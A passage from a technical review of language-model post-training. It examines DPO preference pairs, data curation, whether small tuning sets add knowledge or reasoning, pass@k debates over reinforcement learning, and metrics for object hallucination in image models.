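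The mathematics of DPO suggests a reason. Write π₊(y|x) for the share of answer y among the chosen answers to a prompt and π₋(y|x) for its share among the rejected ones, and suppose that the data draw the two answers independently. If a pair consists of answers a and b, the odds that a is the chosen one are π₊(a)π₋(b) to π₊(b)π₋(a). That is a Bradley–Terry model with reward log(π₊/π₋). Putting this reward into the formula for the best possible model from the first section gives

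π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · (π₊(y|x) / π₋(y|x))^(1/β) / Z(x)

Training raises an answer's probability relative to another's if its ratio of frequency among the chosen answers to frequency among the rejected ones is higher. If the rejected answers come from the starting model and β is 1, the rejected distribution π₋ cancels with the starting model's distribution π₀. The tuned model then reproduces the distribution of chosen answers, so it can't do better than they do. Real training differs from this ideal because β is usually much smaller than 1, the two answers in a pair are not independent, and a network that learns from one answer also changes its probabilities for others.

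The finding fits poorly with delta learning, which relies more on the difference between two answers than on their quality and is behind much of Olmo 3's preference data. Pan and colleagues' results with low/worst pairs offer limited support for delta learning. The win rate and mathematics score rose slightly even though the chosen answers were poor, but MMLU and IFEval scores fell.

"Quality" in these experiments means a reward model's score, and the previous section showed that reward models can learn preferences about length and layout. The highest-scoring answers may therefore differ from the others in style as well as substance. If they do, we would expect a much larger effect on the judged score than on tests with answer keys, which is what the experiments found.

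### Curation and the mix of tasks

To check whether the labels were reliable, Djuhera and colleagues scored every pair in their five datasets with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, its scores matched the labels for only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the mismatches must be the reward model's mistakes, but others came from pairs of nearly identical answers, whose labels carry little information.

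They then built a new mixture, UltraMix, from all five. Their first version kept pairs with a well-written prompt and a chosen answer that scored fairly high and higher than the rejected one. With this filter alone, the tuned Llama model averaged 54.2 on 14 tests, barely above the 54.0 for the best original dataset, which was much larger. The filter had removed useful kinds of tasks along with bad labels. When the researchers added 17,000 more pairs on mathematics and coding and 3,000 on information-seeking and reasoning, the average rose to 56.0.

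| Test | Llama: before | Llama: UltraMix | Qwen: before | Qwen: UltraMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.3 | 64.6 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 82.5 | 71.3 | 82.7 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 57.9 | 69.1 | 72.7 | 82.3 |

These gains are on tests with right answers, so the claim that preference tuning changes only style is too strong. Scores rose by 6 to 11 points on tasks where the model writes out a solution, but by only about 2 points on MMLU, where it mostly needs to know the answer. However, these gains came from a dataset of 190,000 pairs, which is far from small. HelpSteer raised the 14-test average by less than half a point for both models, and Djuhera and colleagues attribute its weak effect to its limited size.

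Oh and colleagues tested whether picking the most informative pairs could compensate for a small budget. They selected the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implied reward. This made each training cycle about 20 times slower and gave no consistent advantage over picking pairs at random. With DeBERTa as the judge, selection prevented most of the breakdowns on harmlessness, but on UltraFeedback the Llama model lost an average of 9.4 points with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones.

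### How far a few hundred pairs go

Training on a very small preference dataset can make a model perform worse. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using different numbers of human-labelled pairs. A language model compared their summaries with reference summaries for 2,048 posts. Untuned Qwen-2.5-7B won 41% of these comparisons, but only 20% after training on 230 pairs. It needed about 6,000 pairs to get back to 42%, and reached 53% with 12,000.

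Banerjee and colleagues plausibly suggest that a small training set damages a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve on it. Two other models, which could barely summarize before training, had little skill to lose and didn't show the dip. But training began with SFT on the chosen summaries before DPO, so the fall can't be attributed to the comparisons. The win rate also doesn't show whether the summaries became less accurate or just less appealing.

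Pairs written and labelled by a language model worked much better than human-labelled ones. Most of the improvement came within the first $100 of synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that this amount buys about 5,000 synthetic summarization pairs or 76 human ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the highest win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with 10,000 human-labelled pairs. The judge was also a language model and may have favored summaries of the kind that language models write, although it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other.

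Developers with a fixed budget also have to decide whether to spend any of it on preference pairs. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, divided totals of 100 to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and preference pairs, in more than 1,000 training runs on summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. Demonstrations alone did best below 1,000 examples. Above that, the best share of preference pairs grew with the total. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000, three quarters of them demonstrations.

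DPO applied directly to a pretrained model did poorly, especially on mathematics. Using less than a tenth of the budget for SFT on demonstrations first improved mathematics results by 15% to 20%. So the small preference datasets this report covers seem to work best when added to SFT, and a gain from the whole pipeline shouldn't be credited to the preference pairs alone.

### Do the comparisons matter, or only the good answers?

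If training on only the good answer in each preference pair gives the same result as training on the whole pair, the comparison with the rejected answer added nothing. Pan and colleagues tested this by continuing SFT on the best answers to their 4,603 prompts. The win rate rose to 18.7, against 20.9 with the best DPO version, and the GSM8K score was 78.7, against 78.4. The small gain in mathematics therefore didn't need the rejected answers. On MMLU, SFT lowered the score from 62.1 to 60.4 while DPO raised it slightly to 62.8, so DPO's advantage came mostly from avoiding a loss.

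For some tasks, training a model to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones can hurt its performance. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) trained models to fill a gap in a program without inventing code that doesn't belong there. SFT on the correct completions scored within about one point of ORPO, which also uses the incorrect ones, on exact matches. DPO on the same pairs collapsed. The paper attributes this to the task's need for the model to stop at the right place. DPO rewards a completion for being unlike the rejected one, and running past the end of the gap is one way to do that.

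At the other extreme, the choice of loss made little difference when each answer was a single label. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Each preference pair had the correct label as the chosen answer and the incorrect label as the rejected one. With 283,000 examples, SFT reached 89.9% accuracy, DPO alone 89.5%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.1%. Each figure comes from one run, so the order of the three methods is uncertain.

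Reinforcement learning on the same preferences can improve reasoning more than DPO. Ivison and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, on five datasets. PPO averaged 1.3 points higher on reasoning and 2.9 higher on coding, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness, with no difference in factuality. When they used UltraFeedback with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Tülu 2's GSM8K score rose from 46.0 to 58.0, while its factuality score stayed at 55.4.

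Another of their measurements helps explain how a model can solve more problems without knowing more. They sampled 16 answers per problem from Tülu 2 before any preference tuning and used the same reward model to pick one. The chosen answers were right 67.0% of the time, compared with 58.0% after PPO. Tülu 2 was therefore already writing correct solutions to many problems that it usually got wrong. The PPO-trained models were also far more likely than the DPO-trained ones to work through a problem step by step without an example to follow, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

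Longer PPO training doesn't keep improving accuracy. Ivison and colleagues ran PPO for three passes through the prompts. The AlpacaEval win rate was still rising at the end, but IFEval scores peaked about halfway through the first pass and GSM8K scores peaked at the end of that pass. MMLU scores stayed roughly level. A developer who used win rate to decide when to stop would have ended up with a model that was worse at following precise instructions and solving math problems than it had been earlier in training.

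### Can tuning teach a new fact?

MMLU can't show whether a model has learned something specific, because its questions don't cover the training data. A direct test needs facts that the model could not have seen in pretraining. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) collected a set of 100 news events, called Facts100, from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data end. Each event has a direct question, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus). The two-step question tests whether the model can use a fact, not just repeat it.

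They tested the pretrained model and a version tuned on 2,700 demonstrations of answering questions in steps. The demonstrations contained no events from after the cutoff. They then introduced the new facts by continuing pretraining on the event descriptions, fine-tuning on the direct questions with the event and answer as the response, putting the event in the prompt, or combining the last two. A GPT-4o model graded the answers.

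| How the model got the facts | Direct: pretrained | Direct: tuned to reason | Two-step: pretrained | Two-step: tuned to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It didn't | 8 | 32 | 12 | 27 |
| Continued pretraining | 35 | 34 | 16 | 39 |
| Fine-tuning on the direct questions | 65 | 81 | 37 | 55 |
| Event in the prompt | 49 | 86 | 34 | 71 |
| Fine-tuning and event in the prompt | 100 | 100 | 51 | 71 |

The first row shows that a model's score can rise without a matching gain in knowledge. Tuning raised the number of correct direct answers from 8 to 32 without supplying any facts about the events. Perhaps the tuned model guessed better from what it knew about famous people, or answered the question where the pretrained model had rambled.

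Scores on the direct questions after fine-tuning are no better as evidence of understanding, because the model had trained on those questions and answers. The two-step questions are more informative because it had never trained on them. On these, fine-tuning raised the pretrained model's score from 12 to 37 and the reasoning-tuned model's from 27 to 55. With 100 questions, a score near 50 has a standard error of about 5 points, so gains of 25 and 28 points are unlikely to be due to chance. Tuning can therefore add facts, and a model can use some of them to answer questions it hasn't seen.

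It is an inefficient way to do so. The reasoning-tuned model got 71 two-step questions right when the event was in its prompt, but only 55 when it had to recall it. The pretrained model answered only 49 of the direct questions correctly, even with the fact in its prompt. Much of what earlier training contributed was the ability to use a fact, whether it was in the prompt or recalled.

When the models got two-step questions wrong, it was often because they had recalled the event incorrectly, though the reasoning-tuned model did so less often. Raghavendra and colleagues link this to a 2024 finding by Gekhman and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on new knowledge can lead it to hallucinate, or state invented facts. Training a model on answers it has no basis for may teach it to answer confidently even when it doesn't know.

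All of this evidence comes from training on demonstrations. Preference pairs should be worse at teaching a fact, because DPO can lower its loss just by making a rejected singer less likely, without making "Miley Cyrus" more likely. A test like Facts100 that used preference pairs instead of demonstrations would show how large the difference is.

### Fewer mistakes, or fewer statements

Developers can also use preference pairs to reward accuracy directly. They might have the model write several biographies of the same person, check the claims in each, and mark the biography with fewer errors in each pair as chosen. If the tuned model's biographies then contain fewer errors, the drop could have three different explanations.

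Suppose, using invented figures, that a model's biography of someone had ten claims before tuning, six of them right, and that 80% of its claims are right after tuning. The model may have learned new facts, such as the person's birthplace, which it couldn't give before however anyone asked. Or it may be stating what it already knew more accurately. For example, it may always have given the right birthplace when asked directly but sometimes written a different one in a longer text, until tuning stopped this. In either case, eight of ten claims are now right. Or the model may be making fewer claims. If the new biography has five claims and four are right, the reader gets four correct facts instead of six.

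Reporting the number of correct claims as well as the percentage shows when a model is saying less. The Gemma model that gave empty replies is the extreme case, since it made no false statements. Researchers can distinguish learning from better recall by asking the untuned model direct questions many times, or by testing the tuned model on people who did not appear in its training pairs. Any improvement on those people can't come from facts about them in the pairs.

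If the model wrote both biographies in a pair, the chosen one contains only claims that the model could already produce. The label can still help. A model that sometimes gives 1867 and sometimes 1871 as a person's date of birth may learn to give the right one if the chosen answer consistently has it. But a label that covers a whole biography doesn't identify which claim was wrong, and a few thousand labels can resolve only a small number of such inconsistencies. Any broad improvement from such pairs would have to come mostly from better recall or greater caution.

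Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiment in the previous section comes close to testing whether preference-tuned models know more. With the effect of style cancelled out, preference tuning made their model more accurate about material it had already trained on. Its answers were long, so the gain didn't come from saying less. The model may have learned a little from the reference answers in the preference pairs, or become better at recalling what it had read.

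## Can about a thousand examples improve reasoning?

A small dataset should do more for reasoning than for knowledge, because a model can apply one method to thousands of problems but has to learn each fact separately. Researchers have tested this mostly with worked solutions as demonstrations, and less often with preference pairs.

### General answers or worked solutions

Raghavendra and colleagues, who built the Facts100 test, also tuned two copies of the pretrained Llama-3-8B on 1,000 demonstrations each. One copy was tuned on the LIMA data and the other on worked solutions from the training set of GSM8K, the school mathematics test. On GSM8K's test problems, the LIMA-tuned model got 14.7% right and the mathematics-tuned model got 46.5% right. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems using LIMA's judging instructions, it chose the LIMA-tuned model's answer 84.4% of the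 time.

The format of the answers probably explains much of this. GSM8K's solutions are a terse series of small questions and calculations, followed by a row of hash marks and a number, while LIMA's answers read like those of a helpful person. On a second test, which asked two-step questions about people and events, the judge preferred the more accurate model. A model tuned on 1,000 examples of the task scored 36% and the LIMA-tuned model scored 21%, and the judge favored the first model's answers by 57% to 20%. So whether win rates agree with accuracy may depend on the task.

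### What the extra examples improve

To find out what the model was learning, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort by type the errors the model made after training on 0, 100, 1,000 and all of the available demonstrations. The types were format, arithmetic and reasoning errors, and a wrong answer could have more than one. Format errors leveled off after 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full set, which for mathematics was about 7,500 examples.

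Accuracy kept rising past about 100 examples, where it should have stopped if tuning had taught only a format. The paper also reports that the total number of mistakes follows the number of reasoning errors more closely than the number of format errors. This is weaker evidence, because for mathematics the two correlations are nearly the same (r² of 0.98 and 0.93), and GPT-4o checked only wrong answers for reasoning errors, so the number of these errors tends to fall whenever accuracy rises.

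Accuracy P grew with the number of demonstrations D roughly as a power law:

P = a · D^(1/b)

A larger b means extra examples help less. For Llama-3-8B on mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so ten times as many examples multiply the score by 10^(1/7.66), or 1.35. For the same model on programming, b is 23.43, and ten times as many examples raise the score by only about 10%. The table shows the mathematics scores from the fitted curves for three pretrained models.

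| Pretrained model | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 7,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 35.5 | 48.0 | 62.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.6 | 32.7 | 49.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.8 | 14.9 | 21.5 |

The curves can't hold far beyond the range that the researchers measured, because Llama-3-8B's would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples. Within that range, pretraining matters more than the amount of tuning data. Llama-2-7B tuned on every available example scores well below Llama-3-8B tuned on 100 examples. Part of this difference could come from test problems leaking into Llama-3's pretraining data, but Llama-3-8B's scores rose similarly on GSM1k, a set of newly written problems of the same kind.

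Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. Their results refute the claim that a few examples are enough to reach a model's best performance on a task, but not the claim that the ability was already there, because training can improve accuracy by eliciting an ability the model already has. Llama-3-8B's pretraining included a great deal of mathematics, and the extra GSM8K solutions may have made it use what it had learned more consistently. The researchers chose to test every model without worked examples in the prompt, so the scores don't show how well the untuned model would have done with a good prompt.

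### About a thousand long solutions

School mathematics is easy by current standards. In early 2025, several groups tried to produce a much larger improvement on competition problems with a similar number of examples. Their demonstrations came mostly from reasoning models, which write thousands of words of working before they answer, checking steps and abandoning approaches along the way. Three of these studies tuned the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

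*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 demonstrations, with solutions written by people and by several models, including DeepSeek-R1. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 solutions from Google's Gemini. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used 4,618 solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview in its main experiments on the content of solutions. None of the three papers used preference pairs.

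| | LIMO | s1 | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 817 | 1,000 | 4,618 |
| AIME 2024, before and after | 16.5, 57.1 | 26.7, 50.0 | 16.7, 40.0 |
| MATH-500, before and after | 79.4, 94.8 | 84.0, 92.6 | 84.8, 89.2 |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a single-run score by 3.3 points, and the three papers' scores for the same starting model differ by 10 points. These figures are therefore a poor basis for ranking the datasets, but gains of 23 to 41 points are far too large to be noise of this kind. Scores also rose on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 48.0 to 66.7 with LIMO and from 49.0 to 56.6 with s1.

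Selecting so few examples took a lot of work. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems. They dropped any that an ordinary mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, and then any that strong reasoning models solved too often. Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,029 questions, removed those that either of two Qwen models could answer, and sampled from the rest across 50 fields, favoring long solutions.

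This selection made a clear difference. With the length of the model's thinking capped, training on the 1,000 selected examples gave a score of 50.0 on AIME 2024, while 1,000 random examples gave 36.7 and 1,000 chosen only for variety gave 26.7. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3, one more problem solved than with the selected 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −13 to +20 points, so the experiment can't establish whether the other 58,000 examples helped.

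Ye and colleagues tested the difficulty of the problems and the quality of the solutions separately. To test difficulty, they made three sets of 500 problems, from easy to hard, and had DeepSeek-R1 solve them all. The model trained on the hardest set scored 51.5 on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than the one trained on the easiest. But the hardest problems came from past AIME contests, so they were also the most similar to the test. To test quality, they sorted solutions to 500 problems into five levels by how well each solution explained and checked its steps. The model trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME 2024 and 12 points higher on MATH-500 than the one trained on the worst.

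Muennighoff and colleagues also raised the model's score without further training. When the model was about to stop thinking, they blocked the token that would have ended it and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry", then rereads the word after "Wait" and finds the third. The method raised the AIME 2024 score from 50.0 to 56.7, which is two more problems solved.

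### How much depends on pretraining

LIMO also tested the same 817 demonstrations on an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has the same architecture and number of parameters as Qwen2.5. After tuning, the older model scored 10.0 on AIME 2024 and about 60 on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5 scored 57.1 and 94.8. According to Ye and colleagues, the main difference is that Qwen2.5's pretraining included more and better mathematics and code. The models' later training also differed, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap, but the demonstrations clearly weren't enough by themselves.

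Ye and colleagues propose that a few demonstrations can bring out complex reasoning if pretraining has supplied the knowledge and the model has room to write long solutions. Muennighoff and colleagues believe their training activates an ability the model already had, and liken this to the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) treats their s1 result as showing that reasoning is latent in the pretrained weights.

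The model may have already seen the test problems, since AIME 2024 took place months before Qwen2.5's release and its problems are easy to find online. To reduce this risk, Ye and colleagues added tests from recent Chinese examinations, in Chinese. The training data contained no Chinese problems, yet the score on problems from the 2024 national high school league rose from 27.3 to 75.4. Memorized answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain. It still isn't clear how much of the gain came from pretraining and how much from the demonstrations, because the demonstrations contain the work of stronger models and could have taught Qwen2.5 new methods.

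### Correct steps or a sensible order

If the demonstrations taught new mathematics, mistakes in them should do a lot of harm. Li and colleagues tested this by damaging their 4,618 solutions in different ways and training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. They averaged each trained model's scores over four sets of competition problems.

| Training solutions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.2 |
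| Correct and intact | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answer | 63.1 |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Steps of the thinking in random order | 56.1 |
| Steps of the thinking deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5 |
| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues also trained the model on an equal number of other QwQ solutions that had wrong final answers. This lowered its average score by only 3.2 points, mostly because it failed three more problems on AIME 2024. The s1 data are further evidence that training solutions needn't all be correct, since a grader found that only 53.6% of them were. A model can't have learned arithmetic from solutions in which most of the digits are random. It must have used arithmetic it already knew, and learned from the demonstrations to work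 at length, check itself and change its approach.

The experiment shows that a model with good mathematical pretraining can tolerate many errors in its demonstrations, as long as each step follows from the one before. Li and colleagues' summary, that structure matters and content doesn't, goes too far. Randomizing every digit in the demonstrations ruined the model, presumably because it learned to write random digits itself. A solution with a wrong final answer may also be sound up to its last few lines.

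These results also suggest that length is not only a matter of style. Tuning on the intact solutions increased the average answer on AIME 2024 from 825 tokens to 15,902. Much of that extra text is work the model needs to find the answer, and training on short solutions to the same problems lowered accuracy on all four tests. But length didn't help when the steps didn't make sense together. Models trained on shuffled steps wrote even longer answers than those trained on intact ones, yet their accuracy was close to the starting model's. More than 92% of their answers opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

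### Pairs of right and wrong solutions

Preference pairs can train reasoning if the chosen solution is correct and the rejected one isn't. The pairs in PRM800k are of this type, and training on them slightly raised Tülu 2's reasoning average. But a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps, and ordinary DPO penalizes the whole solution.

Step-DPO, which Lai and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids this by comparing single steps. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) explains that it keeps the correct beginning of a solution and trains only on what comes next: the first wrong step is the rejected answer and a correct step from the same point is the chosen one. If h stands for the steps so far, s⁺ for the correct next step and s⁻ for the wrong one, the loss is

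loss = −log σ(β log(π(s⁺|x, h) / π₀(s⁺|x, h)) − β log(π(s⁻|x, h) / π₀(s⁻|x, h)))

In the problem about numbers below 1,000, h would contain the counts of multiples of 2 (499) and multiples of 5 (199). The wrong step subtracts both from 999 to get 301. The correct step starts from the fact that the 99 multiples of 10 are in both counts. The model is now trained on the one decision that separates the two solutions. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Step-DPO notably improves results on word problems.

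*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) keeps whole solutions but changes the loss. The model writes many solutions to each problem, and each pair contains one with a right final answer and one with a wrong final answer. After training on these pairs, the model writes new solutions for the next round. The method adds the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen solution, −log π(y⁺|x), to the DPO loss, which penalizes the model if the correct solution becomes less likely. When the researchers trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on GSM8K problems with DPO alone, the correct solutions became less likely. Accuracy reached 61.8%, less than the full method achieved after one round.

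Such pairs seem to do more than SFT on the same chosen solutions, judging by the probabilities of correct and wrong solutions after training. SFT on the correct solutions also raised the probability of the wrong ones, almost to that of the correct ones, because the two share so much wording. Training on pairs with the extra term raised the probability of the correct solutions and lowered that of the wrong ones.

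Whether this improves accuracy depends on the data. Pan and colleagues found no benefit on GSM8K, but they used general chat data in which the rejected answers weren't necessarily wrong. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports a more favorable result with math pairs. The researchers first trained Gemma-7B with one, two or three passes of SFT, then with several rounds of a multi-turn version of DPO.

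| SFT before preference training | GSM8K, with gain from preference training | MATH, with gain from preference training |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 80.6 (+5.5) | 46.7 (+5.6) |
| Two passes | 82.4 (+7.1) | 49.8 (+5.8) |
| Three passes | 83.9 (+6.4) | 51.2 (+5.1) |

The gain from preference training hardly depended on how much SFT came before, so preference training wasn't just making up for too little SFT. But this SFT didn't include the chosen solutions from the later rounds, and training on those alone might have helped. Adding an SFT term to preference training lowered accuracy here. The term kept correct solutions more probable, but it narrowed the log-probability gap between correct and wrong solutions from 184 to 96. The researchers conclude that the term helps mainly when the model has had too little SFT.

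### One try and a hundred tries

Repeated sampling helps distinguish a new ability from more reliable use of an old one. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on one try, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The pass@k score on a test is the average over its problems.

Nobody knows p exactly. Drawing k answers once and looking for a correct one gives a very noisy estimate, so researchers usually draw a larger number n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

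pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. If there are fewer than k wrong answers, the fraction is 0 and pass@k is 1.

Suppose a test has two problems, and a developer samples 200 answers to each, before and after training. The figures are invented.

| | Correct before | Correct after |
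|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 80 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Problem B | 10 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| pass@1 | 22.5% | 45% |
| pass@100 | 99.9% | 50% |

Before training, a set of 100 answers to problem B would almost certainly include a correct one, since the chance of having none is C(190, 100) / C(200, 100), or about 0.0008. After training, the set would include no correct answers. Accuracy on one try has doubled, but the share of problems the model can solve in 100 tries has halved. If the model had still solved problem B 10 times, pass@1 would have risen to 47.5% and pass@100 would have stayed at 99.9%, which is the usual sign of elicitation.

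Li and colleagues made a similar comparison using a larger set of 17,000 demonstrations. On a test of olympiad problems, one answer from a tuned model was about as accurate as the best of 2 to 16 answers from the same model before tuning, as picked by a perfect checker. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight tries, and it gained little from tuning. So the models that improved most could already find solutions within a few attempts.

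### Does reinforcement learning add new solutions?

Most of the argument over pass@k is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. It needs no demonstrations or preference labels. The argument still matters for preference pairs made from a model's own solutions, because those pairs also contain only what the model can already write.

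In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better when given one try at each problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on only 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad mathematics.

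| Training steps | Omni-MATH: pass@1 | Omni-MATH: pass@256 | MATH-500: pass@1 | MATH-500: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 barely fell. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 points on the Omni-MATH test problems, where pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. The later training therefore mostly improved the model's performance on problems it had trained on, and somewhat narrowed the range of problems it could solve given many attempts.

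Yue and colleagues also listed which AIME 2024 problems a model could solve at least once in 1,024 tries. Before training, the model solved 23 of the 30. Afterwards it solved 19, all of them among the original 23. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. They found at least one sound solution for five of six problems with the untrained model, with a seventh too unclear to judge, and for four of six with the trained model. Results were similar in programming, where it is much harder to pass a set of tests by guessing.

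By contrast, a Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did better than its starting model however many tries each was given. Yue and colleagues conclude that demonstrations can teach a model new ways of reasoning. This may also apply to LIMO and s1, whose training solutions came largely from stronger models. But DeepSeek used about 800,000 demonstrations, so the result is poor evidence about what a thousand can do.

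### Why the range can narrow

In theory, training with a reward for correct answers shouldn't make a solvable problem unsolvable. However rarely the starting model solves a problem, the best possible model under a penalty for moving away from the starting model solves it more often. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the loss of the ability to solve some problems to the small number of solutions the model writes for each problem during training.

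Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, and training samples eight solutions at a time. The chance that all eight are wrong is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. GRPO, the common training method, compares each solution with the others in its group, so it learns nothing from a group of eight failures. Meanwhile, successes on easier problems make the model's solutions less varied, and the rare correct approach may disappear before training has rewarded it, even though the starting model would have had about a 92% chance of finding it in 256 tries.

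Zhou tested a remedy that trains the model normally on problems it solves at least once in eight tries and keeps it close to its starting point on the others. Across three runs with Qwen2.5-7B, this improved both pass@1 and pass@256 over ordinary GRPO, so the narrowing is at least partly a fault in the training method that developers can fix. The remedy preserves solutions the model could already find but, as Zhou says, doesn't discover new ones.

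### The dispute in 2026

By late 2026, most of the evidence supported the view that this training makes existing abilities more reliable, at least for the open models that researchers could examine. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) with their starting models, all of which could already write long solutions. Yang divided the gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and "reach", which means solving problems that the starting model got wrong in eight finished tries. Because luck can make either model look better on a few problems, Yang subtracted the reverse cases, in which only the starting model succeeded.

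Reach added at most 2.1 points on each of four sets of mathematics and physics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, 3.5% still counted after Yang resampled or read the solutions. With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, about four fifths of the change came from finishing answers within the limit. On problems where the trained models did better under the 4,000-token limit, they scored 68% and the starting models 44%. Judged by an answer key alone, that difference would have looked like a gain in reasoning, but the starting models scored 80% when they had 64,000 tokens.

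In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the gain from reinforcement learning without changing the untrained model's parameters. Training had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the untrained model to begin every answer with "Alright", as the trained one did, raised accuracy to 13.2%, which recovered about a third of the gain. Using the trained model's token wherever the two models preferred different ones, at about 4% of positions, raised it to 18.4%. With 256 tries, this mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so most of the accuracy gain was possible without narrowing the range of solvable problems as much as training did. The later token choices mattered more than the opening word, and inserting "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce their effect.

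Others argue that the usual experiments stop too early or use the wrong problems. Yang cites 2025 work by Liu and colleagues reporting that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a partial consensus that training mainly improves selection among solutions where the model already succeeds, but may produce new behavior on tasks at the edge of its ability. That would explain some of the disagreement, since a standard benchmark may contain few tasks at that edge.

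Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods. They suggest that better exploration, or training in which the model interacts with an environment over many turns, might produce new abilities. On this view, the starting model's pass@256 is a limit only on particular training methods. Experiments on models of up to 32 billion parameters also don't show what happens in the much larger training runs of the leading laboratories.

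## Do preference pairs make a model rely more on the image it is shown?

An image-reading model converts a picture into a series of vectors and passes them to a language model together with the question. This makes grounding easier to test than in text-only models, because a researcher can delete, blur or replace the picture without changing the question.

Deleting the pictures from a test shows how much a model's answers depend on them. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly with the pictures and 45% without them, because some answers are easy to guess. If preference tuning raises these scores to 66% and 51%, the model may just have become better at guessing. If only the score with pictures rises, to 66%, the whole gain depends on the pictures. Deleting the pictures from the training data instead shows whether the model needed them to learn what it did from the preference pairs.

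### Counting invented objects

Most research on this question measures object hallucination, which is when a model mentions objects that aren't in the picture. Language models are prone to it because they have learned which objects usually appear together, so they may mention a couch when describing a living room that doesn't have one.

The standard measure, CHAIR, compares the objects in a description with a list that people have made of the objects in the picture. It has two versions:

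CHAIRᵢ = invented object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIRₛ = descriptions with at least one invented object / all descriptions

Object coverage measures what a description leaves out. It is the share of the listed objects that the description mentions.

Suppose a picture has ten listed objects, and a description mentions six of them and two invented ones. CHAIRᵢ is 25% and coverage is 60%. If the model learns to leave out the two invented objects, CHAIRᵢ falls to 0 and coverage stays at 60%. If it instead stops after naming four real objects, CHAIRᵢ also falls to 0, but coverage drops to 40%.

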